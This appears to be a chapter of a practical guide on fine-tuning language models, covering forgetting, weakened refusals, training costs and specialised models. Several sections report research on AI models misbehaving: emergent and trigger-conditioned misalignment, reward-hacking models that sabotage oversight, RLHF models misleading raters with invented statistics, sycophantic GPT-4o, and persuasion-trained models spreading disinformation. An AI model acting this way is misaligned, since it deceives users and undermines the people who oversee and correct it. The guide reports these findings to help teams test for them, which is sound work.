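*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in SFT to places where the model confidently predicts one word but the training text has another. For example, if the model is almost certain that a reply should open with "Hello" but the agents always write "Hiya", SFT makes large adjustments to learn the greeting, and these can disturb unrelated behaviour. Forgetting can happen even when the examples are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model of classification that fitting the style of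 correct examples can shift the line between right and wrong answers.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning seems to do less of this damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. They ran SFT and GRPO dozens of times with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed under GRPO but fell substantially under SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths.

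The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose the model has three ways of answering a refund question:

| Reply | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on agents' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the model's own style | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Correct, in the agents' style | 10% | 20% | 100% |
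| Wrong refund period | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained models in this idealised example are always right. The distance each has moved from the original model $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after SFT. Reinforcement learning dropped the wrong reply and kept the proportions of the other two, which is the smallest change that makes the model always right. Of course, a company that wants the agents' style would need to reward it, and would then have to accept some of the extra distance.

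In the language model experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. In a much smaller image experiment, it explained 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels in the image experiment were closest to the original model's behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples are far from what the model would have written.

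Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and penalizes bad ones, and a further test on the science questions separated the effects of these two features. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for the rest, preserved other skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that used fixed good and bad answers from elsewhere, affected other skills much as SFT did. If the model sometimes gets the answer right, a small team could have it answer each training message several times and run SFT on the replies its experts approve, without building a reinforcement learning system.

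### A lower learning rate

A November 2026 study, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, suggests that much of the forgetting attributed to SFT comes from poor settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with SFT at many learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). One run with lower values for both scored 1.03 percentage points less on tool use than a more aggressive run, but kept 9.27 points more on nine other abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 items, so the difference on it is about one question.

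They also compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and a copy of it that can see the expert's demonstration supplies the target probabilities. These are the results when they chose the settings for both the new task and the old abilities:

| New task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 points | 37.0 / 3.2 points |
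| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 points | 28.5 / 2.1 points |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 points | 26.7 / 5.4 points |

If the team had chosen the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) settings by the chemistry score alone, it would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 elsewhere. On the bar exam, choosing the settings carefully wasn't enough, because SFT could gain only 7.3 points if the team allowed a loss of no more than 3 points elsewhere.

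This weakens the case for reinforcement learning but doesn't settle it. On Llama 3.1 8B, well-tuned SFT matched GRPO on the new task with almost no forgetting, but most of the other comparisons were with self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues had also searched many settings, though on a smaller model, so poor tuning may not explain their result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. It also reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly.

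A company has to test a model's other skills directly, because training statistics give little warning of catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss and the movement of the weights, and neither separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. The damage also began early, so stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented it.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of older or more general work into the new training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and measured how much their scores on earlier ones changed. Without replay, the worst-affected model lost 13.93 points. When it also trained on its own outputs for earlier tasks, it lost 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10% and 2.29 points with a budget of 1%. Ordinary replay, which reuses the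 old training data, also worked well, so a team that has kept its old data can start there. A team that wants to protect Spanish replies could generate a few hundred with the original model, check them, and add them to the refund data.

A KL penalty also helps, but it applies only to the training prompts, and a strong one limits what the model can learn. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper, cites an experiment in which training without the penalty collapsed after early progress, and evidence that LoRA preserved a model's general abilities better than full fine-tuning. The travel company can switch a LoRA adapter on for refund messages and off for everything else. With the adapter on, though, the model may still have lost skills that some refund messages need.

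### Weaker refusals

Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behavior too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened the safeguards of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama, though less than harmful data did. The study is old and its rates are a poor guide to current models, but there is no reason to think the problem has gone away. Harmless data can have this effect if it contains no refusals. In a typical set of support replies, for example, the agent grants thousands of requests and refuses none.

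Two of the nine abilities that Joshi and colleagues tested were safety skills, namely refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to trick the model into complying. Most of the forgetting in their experiments was in tasks that require a written answer, which included both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A team that checks only a multiple-choice knowledge test could therefore miss the forgetting. The same gentle settings that protected the other skills kept the overall loss small.

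The support team can add examples of requests its agents rightly refuse, such as a caller asking where an ex-partner is staying. A separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs also helps, because fine-tuning doesn't change it. Some providers also screen the training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected an election-related job submitted for a study on persuasion (described below), but the study reports no similar block on training for sales or social media.

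### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared in a control experiment where the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a security course. The code was just as flawed, so the flaws alone couldn't explain the change, which seemed to depend on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

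Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle ones, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

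Wang and colleagues attribute this misalignment to personas. During pre-training, a model reads many texts by or about villains, cynics and sarcastic advisers, and forms internal features that represent such characters. Training on bad advice strengthens these features because bad advice is easier to predict from a bad character, and the stronger features also affect the model's answers on other subjects. The researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

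Later work broadly supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but it found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the data, and it found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

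The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% of the bad examples produced a rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced 20%.

### How far this is from company data

Most of these datasets contain only bad answers, usually written by a model told to give wrong answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 dataset files from this literature, and the ones it marks as tests contain only misaligned answers. A company's data mostly consist of attempts to help, some of which contain mistakes. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Ordinary human-written data caused misalignment only in models that had become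 slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

A support team that makes honest errors in 5% of its answers probably won't produce a model that gives misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators. But bad data can do harm even at concentrations too low for standard tests to detect the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's. Some misalignment still appeared with only 5% insecure code.

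In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do on a boring road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a boring fishing trip. A company could have the same problem with a single bad source, such as one contractor who wrote all the replies about travel insurance and lied in many of them. The model might behave well until a customer mentioned insurance.

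Repairing a model afterwards is also less certain than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, but still found misalignment when prompts contained coding cues. When test prompts resembled the training prompts, they also found it in GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the code, which was the original control. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that its own quick repairs were largely due to differences in answer length.

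Spotting the problem before training would be better, but models are not yet good at this. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked models to predict which datasets would cause which kinds of misbehaviour. Prompted directly, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time on a balanced set of cases, about the same as guessing. A system that combined a careful reading of the dataset with results from earlier training runs reached an AUROC of 0.80. Removing the examples it flagged in real training data usually improved scores on a multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

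Reward hacking is more likely in company projects, as in the two cases in Cursor's Composer. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### Convincing the rater

When human approval is the reward, an answer can score well by being right or by seeming right. To measure the difference, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The judges had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

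| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that judges thought to try. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't putting in less effort.

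The programming reward used no human judgments. The researchers chose the two simple tests to imitate how their judges checked code. The models are also small and old by current standards. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, as a control, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

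A support agent comparing two replies in 30 seconds has less time than any of these judges. If the booking record isn't on the screen, the agent can only pick the reply that sounds right.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a larger-scale failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering people, ChatGPT endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

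According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Because OpenAI combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much the ratings reward alone contributed.

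The new model scored well on fixed tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, as expected given that it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the positive figures, and it relied on the figures. It has since added such a test and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good.

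### Moloch's Bargain

Customers' approval may be an even worse guide when the model's job is to persuade them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The audiences were simulated. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who each read two versions of a message and picked one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the versions that most of the characters preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content. These are some results for the second method:

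| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

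The largest increase El and Zou report, 188.6% for disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation for Llama is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Results were mixed with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, while election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, although El and Zou describe models as consistently becoming less honest as they become more successful. They also compare the trained models with models that had no extra training, so part of any change could come from the extra training itself and not from the audience's preferences.

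Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the persuasion carried over from the simulation. It is less clear whether the incentive to mislead also carries over, because real shoppers can return a product, which simulated shoppers never receive. If a company rewards the model for clicks or immediate sales, returns don't affect the reward, and the training is more like the simulation.

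### Checks before training

The team should run its regression tests on the starting model before training. It may not need many tests. On each of their three tasks, Joshi and colleagues found that they chose the same settings using three tests, of general knowledge, maths and refusals, as they did using all nine. The support team could replace the maths test with one for a skill it uses, such as replying in Spanish. It can then try several learning rates, starting low, and choose one based on the results for both the refund task and the protected skills.

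Two experts should also read a random sample of the training data. If they read 300 examples and find no harmful or dishonest answers, the true share of such answers is probably below 1%. A random sample could still miss the contractor who lied about insurance, so the experts should also read some examples from every author and topic. If the reward will come from agents' preferences, the rating screen should show the booking and the refund policy, and agents should have enough time to check both.

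### Checks before release

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Other skills | Repeat the regression tests, including written answers | A loss larger than the team has agreed to accept |
| Refusals | Ask for another guest's address, help with a false claim, and other things the model should refuse, along with similar harmless requests | It grants more of the harmful requests or refuses more of the harmless ones |
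| Hidden misbehaviour | Ask general safety questions in the training data's format and about its topics | Harmful answers that appear only in that format or on those topics |
| Misled raters | Have agents judge replies at normal speed, then have experts check the same replies against the records | Agents accept a larger share of the wrong replies than they did from the old model |
| Flattery | Ask a question neutrally, then again from a guest who is angry or sure of the wrong answer | The facts in the reply change to suit the guest |
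| Invented claims | Compare each factual claim in a persuasive message with the source | More unsupported claims than before |

The test for misled raters needs the most replies because it uses only the wrong ones. About 100 wrong replies from each model would usually be enough to detect an increase as large as the one Wen and colleagues found for programs. If 85% of a model's replies are right, the experts would have to check nearly 700 to find 100 wrong ones. A smaller team could collect known mistakes over several months or concentrate on the hardest messages.

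Someone should also have the authority to stop a release when experienced agents think the replies have become worse, even if they can't yet say why. At OpenAI, the testers' unease was the only sign of the problem in the checks before release.

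## Choosing between prompting, task-specific training and a newer general model

Training a model brings a long list of checks with it, so a team should first find out whether something cheaper would fix the problem. It can start by reading about a hundred bad replies and sorting them by cause:

| Cause of the failure | Example at the travel company | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the model what the company wants | It offers vouchers, which managers no longer allow | A better prompt |
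| The model lacks a fact that is written down somewhere | It quotes an airline's old baggage allowance | Retrieval |
| The model has the facts and instructions but follows them unevenly | One reply in ten leaves out the booking number | SFT |
| Experts can recognise a good reply but can't explain what makes it good | Two replies are correct, but agents reliably prefer one for an angry guest | Preference training or reinforcement learning |

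Mistral, a French developer whose models customers can train, recommends starting with prompting because a prompt takes minutes to change, although it also claims that training works significantly better. According to *When to fine tune and when not to*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many teams that train models could probably get good results from long prompts, a few worked examples or a simple sequence of model calls.

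Retrieval searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. It suits facts that change, because someone can correct a baggage allowance by editing one page, whereas a model that had learned the old figure would need more training. The team can test whether better retrieval would help by pasting the right passage into the prompt by hand. If the reply is still wrong, improving the search won't fix it.

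Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model follow a routine more consistently. It can also replace a long prompt, which saves money if the company sends 3,000 words of instructions with every message. Preference training and reinforcement learning come last because they require a supply of judgments or scores in addition to a good prompt, the right documents and a reliable test. Even a trained model usually needs retrieval for facts that change, such as this week's baggage allowance.

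### C3 AI's private programming system

The business software company C3 AI went through these steps. Its programmers use a proprietary "Type System" that isn't in public training data, so general models have never seen it. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate on C3 AI's internal coding test. Giving general models tools and letting them work as agents raised the rate to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes.

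C3 AI then trained its own model, Narwhal, which now handles coding in the company's system, documentation, customer support and tools for agents. The 11% and 60% figures, which come from the company's own test, measure the alternatives to training. They explain why C3 AI wanted to train a model but don't show how much the training helped. A company doing overnight work could tolerate a two-minute wait and might reasonably have stopped at agents and tools.

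### OpenAI's withdrawal

In 2025, OpenAI told businesses that an ordinary GPT model was like an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one was like a tailored suit. On May 7, 2026, it announced that it would close its self-serve training service, and it shut out organisations that had never used the service that same day. On July 2, it shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

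*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it saw fewer uses that required training.

This is a good argument against using SFT to teach a model a reply format. It is weaker where experts can't write down their standards, because better instruction-following only helps if someone can write the instructions. Demand may also have been low because only older models could be trained. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion among developers, one pointed out that customers could use SFT only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. A company comparing a trained GPT-4.1 with an untrained GPT-5.5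 was therefore comparing two generations of models as well as two methods.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. An existing customer who trained a model on the last possible day could therefore use it for only about a week, unless they could arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

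When Sawers wrote in May, Google still let business customers train Gemini models and Amazon still offered training for Claude. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, told developers that a few companies, such as Cursor, were training more than ever, while everyone else was improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model they didn't change. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell to the second group.

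### The companies selling training

Other companies are expanding their fine-tuning services while OpenAI is leaving that business. In February 2026, Amazon extended its reinforcement fine-tuning service to two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Customers supply a small set of prompts and a grader, which can be a program or an AI judge (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). Together AI advertises supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models (*Together Post-Training*).

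Tinker, the service that Bridgewater used, started in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, with up to a trillion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) also reports price cuts, and argues that few companies trained models before because no platform made it cheap and reliable enough. It lists customers' successes in fields such as finance, hardware design and forecasting, but a seller's list leaves out customers who trained a model and went back to prompting. One chart shows a Qwen model scoring 63.2% on a tool-use test after SFT and 70.6% after self-distillation. Joshi and colleagues found no gap between those methods on tool use when they chose the SFT settings carefully, so some of the 7.4-point difference may come from poorly chosen SFT settings.

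The business argument for task-specific training is that competitors can buy the same general model. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) makes this case, citing Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, which have built proprietary systems. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* goes further and predicts that private data and feedback from daily use will compound into an advantage that the large laboratories can't match.

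The argument is convincing about data but less so about weights. A set of 5,000 well-labelled cases should stay useful for much longer than the trained weights, which may be out of date in a year. A company can also put its private expertise into prompts, retrieved documents and tests, and reuse them with the next model. Training helps further when experts can't write their expertise down, or when a small model can do the work far more cheaply.

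### Thomson Reuters

The most ambitious recent case is Thomson, a model that the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. The company first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training. Lorica reports that the training improved performance on the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities.

That result doesn't show that LoRA was at fault. Couch (2026), in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, argues that training all the weights makes a model more prone to losing general abilities, yet Thomson Reuters did that in the final version. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe the safeguards it added: mixing in older kinds of data, limiting changes to the model and checking a wide range of abilities at every stage. These checks used small samples of some benchmarks, and the final evaluation added other benchmarks.

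The training started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that had already been through post-training, and had four stages:

1. The team changed the model's values to follow a public set of principles, partly with DPO.
2. It continued pre-training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, which included legal, regulatory and news material.
3. It used DPO on legal and general answers, and then on longer tasks involving tools.
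4. It used reinforcement learning to teach research and accurate citation with the company's own search tools.

These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B before training | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal agent tasks (one of the ten) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Average of two tax tests | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
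| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Thomson clearly improved on its starting model in law. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, came within 0.3 points of Thomson's legal average without any of Thomson Reuters' training. A company that had waited for GLM-5.2 would have got most of the improvement on these tests without paying for training, but it would not have had a model trained on its own tools and principles.

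The overall average also needs careful interpretation, because about a third of its 5.5-point rise comes from one test, political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting, but factuality fell by 2.5 points and robustness by 6.4.

Experts also rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had written each answer. Overall, they preferred Thomson to all five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly on legal questions but less consistently on general ones. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the others had the open web, so the study tests retrieval as much as training. *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026) describes internal tests in which Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models when all of them had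 only the web, and roughly equal or slightly better when it was connected to the company's content. Outsiders had done little testing when Thomson launched.

The whole effort took two years and cost about $40 million. The final training run cost under $450,000, roughly 1% of that total. Much of the rest went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The company had around 30 scientists and engineers on the project, more than 3,000 legal and tax experts to draw on, and several trillion tokens of its own content.

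Even so, Thomson handles only 5–10% of the model use in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which still sends other work to Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. Thomson mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. This is a sensible use of a specialised model, because the savings on each document add up and a narrow task exposes fewer of the model's weaknesses.

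### Specialised models that general ones overtook

Thomson Reuters is unlikely to be the last company to find a new general model close behind its own. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for one task each:

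| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment about companies (F1) | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines (F1) | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements (F1) | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports (accuracy) | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the financial model on three of the four tasks. The small models cost far less to build than either, yet they won two tasks and nearly tied on sentiment. Training a model for finance in general therefore held up less well than training one for a single task. But the small models were less flexible. The one that found names scored 82.7 when trained on documents similar to the test and 17.2 when trained on general text.

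Adapting language models to medicine has also had disappointing results. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical versions did better in 26.7% of cases and significantly worse in 56.7%. An earlier version, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven of these models on a different set of tasks. There, the medical versions did better in 12.1% of cases, did worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest.

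The likely reason is that the medical models' additional pre-training used public biomedical text, much of which was probably already in the general models' training data. The study chose the best prompt for each model separately, which earlier comparisons often did not. Its result is weak evidence about training on a hospital's own judgments, such as the message-sorting labels that Savage and colleagues used.

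### Comparisons from 2026

Recent results are mixed. Bridgewater's trained model beat the best prompted one on its document tasks and cost much less to run, and Intercom's trained model had a small lead in live customer service. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) concludes that no general model led on every type of task in mid-2026. It also finds that training for a family of tasks works, although gains on that family's benchmark can overstate the improvement elsewhere.

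Training sometimes makes a model cheaper to run without making it better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested Qwen models that had learned to reason in Greek. Their accuracy varied too much between training runs to show which model was best at maths, common sense or logic. But the models trained only on reasoning used 268 to 294 words per correct answer, compared with 1,352 for the original model. Companies usually pay by the token, and for some model families the advantage shrank or reversed when measured in tokens.

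A smaller model may also save money without any training. In *AgentFloor* (2026), the open-weight Gemma 4 26B scored within about 5 percentage points of GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks, and both succeeded around 60% of the time. Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much per successful task on a desktop Mac and about a third as much on a rented cloud chip. GPT-5 is an old model that OpenAI retires on December 11, but the comparison still shows why a company that trains a small model and cuts its costs by 90% should check how much of that saving came from switching to a small model.

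The case for including specialised text in pre-training, rather than only fine-tuning on it, is strongest when that text is unlike ordinary web text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), making specialised text 1–5% of the pre-training data worked better than saving it all for fine-tuning. This held in three fields, including symbolic music and mathematical proofs. Training a 1-billion-parameter model this way cost more than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model cost less to run. Few organisations have enough unusual text, or enough queries, to make this worthwhile.

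### When a new base model arrives

The company has to decide again whenever a new base model comes out, because it can't simply transfer an adapter or trained weights to the new model. It can keep its old model, train the new one, or use the new one with only a prompt. The least expensive way to decide is to run the private test on the old trained model and on the new model without task-specific training, using a prompt written for the new model. If the new model scores higher by more than the margin of error, there may be no reason to train again.

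If it loses, the company has to estimate what another round of training would cost. Labels, demonstrations and test cases carry over, but preference pairs carry over less well because they compare the old model's drafts. The company also has to repeat its regression tests and recheck its AI judge. C3 AI has done this for five generations of models.

There are two ways to reduce the work. Chen and colleagues suggest building each generation increasingly on the company's own previous model, which keeps earlier training but could mean missing improvements in newer open models. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, instead advises fine-tuning the latest general model on the task each time, since the benefit of specialised pre-training shrinks as general models improve. Fine-tuning the latest model is much more realistic for a team with a few thousand labels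 and no research staff.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose the travel company wants to replace a large general model with a small trained one. These are invented but plausible costs:

| Item | How the company arrives at it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 judgments at $4 | $20,000 |
| Engineering | Ten weeks at $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Computing | Several training runs | $3,000 |
| Testing | 1,250 cases, each labelled by two experts at $4 | $10,000 |
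| Total before release | | $73,000 |
| Upkeep | $2,000 a month for monitoring, and $30,000 a year for retraining | $4,500 a month |

The number of months until the project breaks even is

$$T = \frac{F}{qs - u}$$

where $F$ is the cost before release, $q$ is the number of messages a month, $s$ is the saving per message and $u$ is the monthly upkeep. If $qs$ is smaller than $u$, the project never breaks even.

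The saving has two parts:

$$s = (c_g - c_t) + (e_g - e_t)\,m$$

Here $c_g$ and $c_t$ are the costs of running the general and trained models, $e_g$ and $e_t$ are their error rates, and $m$ is the average cost of a mistake. If a reply costs 3 cents from the general model and 0.5 cents from the trained one, the company saves 2.5 cents per reply. If training also cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%, and a mistake costs $5, the company saves another 10 cents per reply on average.

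| Messages a month | Saving per message | Saving a month after upkeep | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2.5 cents | –$4,125 | Never |
| 15,000 | 12.5 cents | –$2,625 | Never |
| 60,000 | 12.5 cents | $3,000 | 24 months |
| 300,000 | 2.5 cents | $3,000 | 24 months |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 cents | $20,500 | 4 months |

A support team with 500 conversations a day handles about 15,000 a month, which is too few to justify training a model just to save money. The team might still train one if mistakes cost much more than $5 each, or if its data can't leave its own computers. At a million messages a month, training quickly pays for itself even if the replies don't improve.

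Two years is a long time in this field. If the general model's price halves to 1.5 cents, the saving on running costs falls to 1 cent. The company with a million messages then needs 13 months to break even, and the one with 300,000 never does. The 10 cents saved through fewer mistakes also disappears if a newer general model or a better prompt brings the error rate down to 8% too.

Published cost comparisons often include only the running cost. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) calls the cost difference between its small medical system and two general models "material" at 10,000 cases a year. The small system costs $72 a year, compared with $110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The saving is at most $56 a year, which wouldn't pay a doctor to check the results for one morning. Computing for training can cost just as little. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17*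 explains how to train a classifier with 4 billion parameters, but the $17 doesn't include the labels or the testing.

### University budgets

A university research group rarely has a million queries, so the savings in that calculation hardly matter to it. It usually trains a model because no existing one can do the task, or because the training is the subject of the research. The computing is often affordable, and Thinking Machines Lab offers research and teaching grants for Tinker. Expert time is harder to find, so a group applying for a grant probably needs money for labelling more than computing credits.

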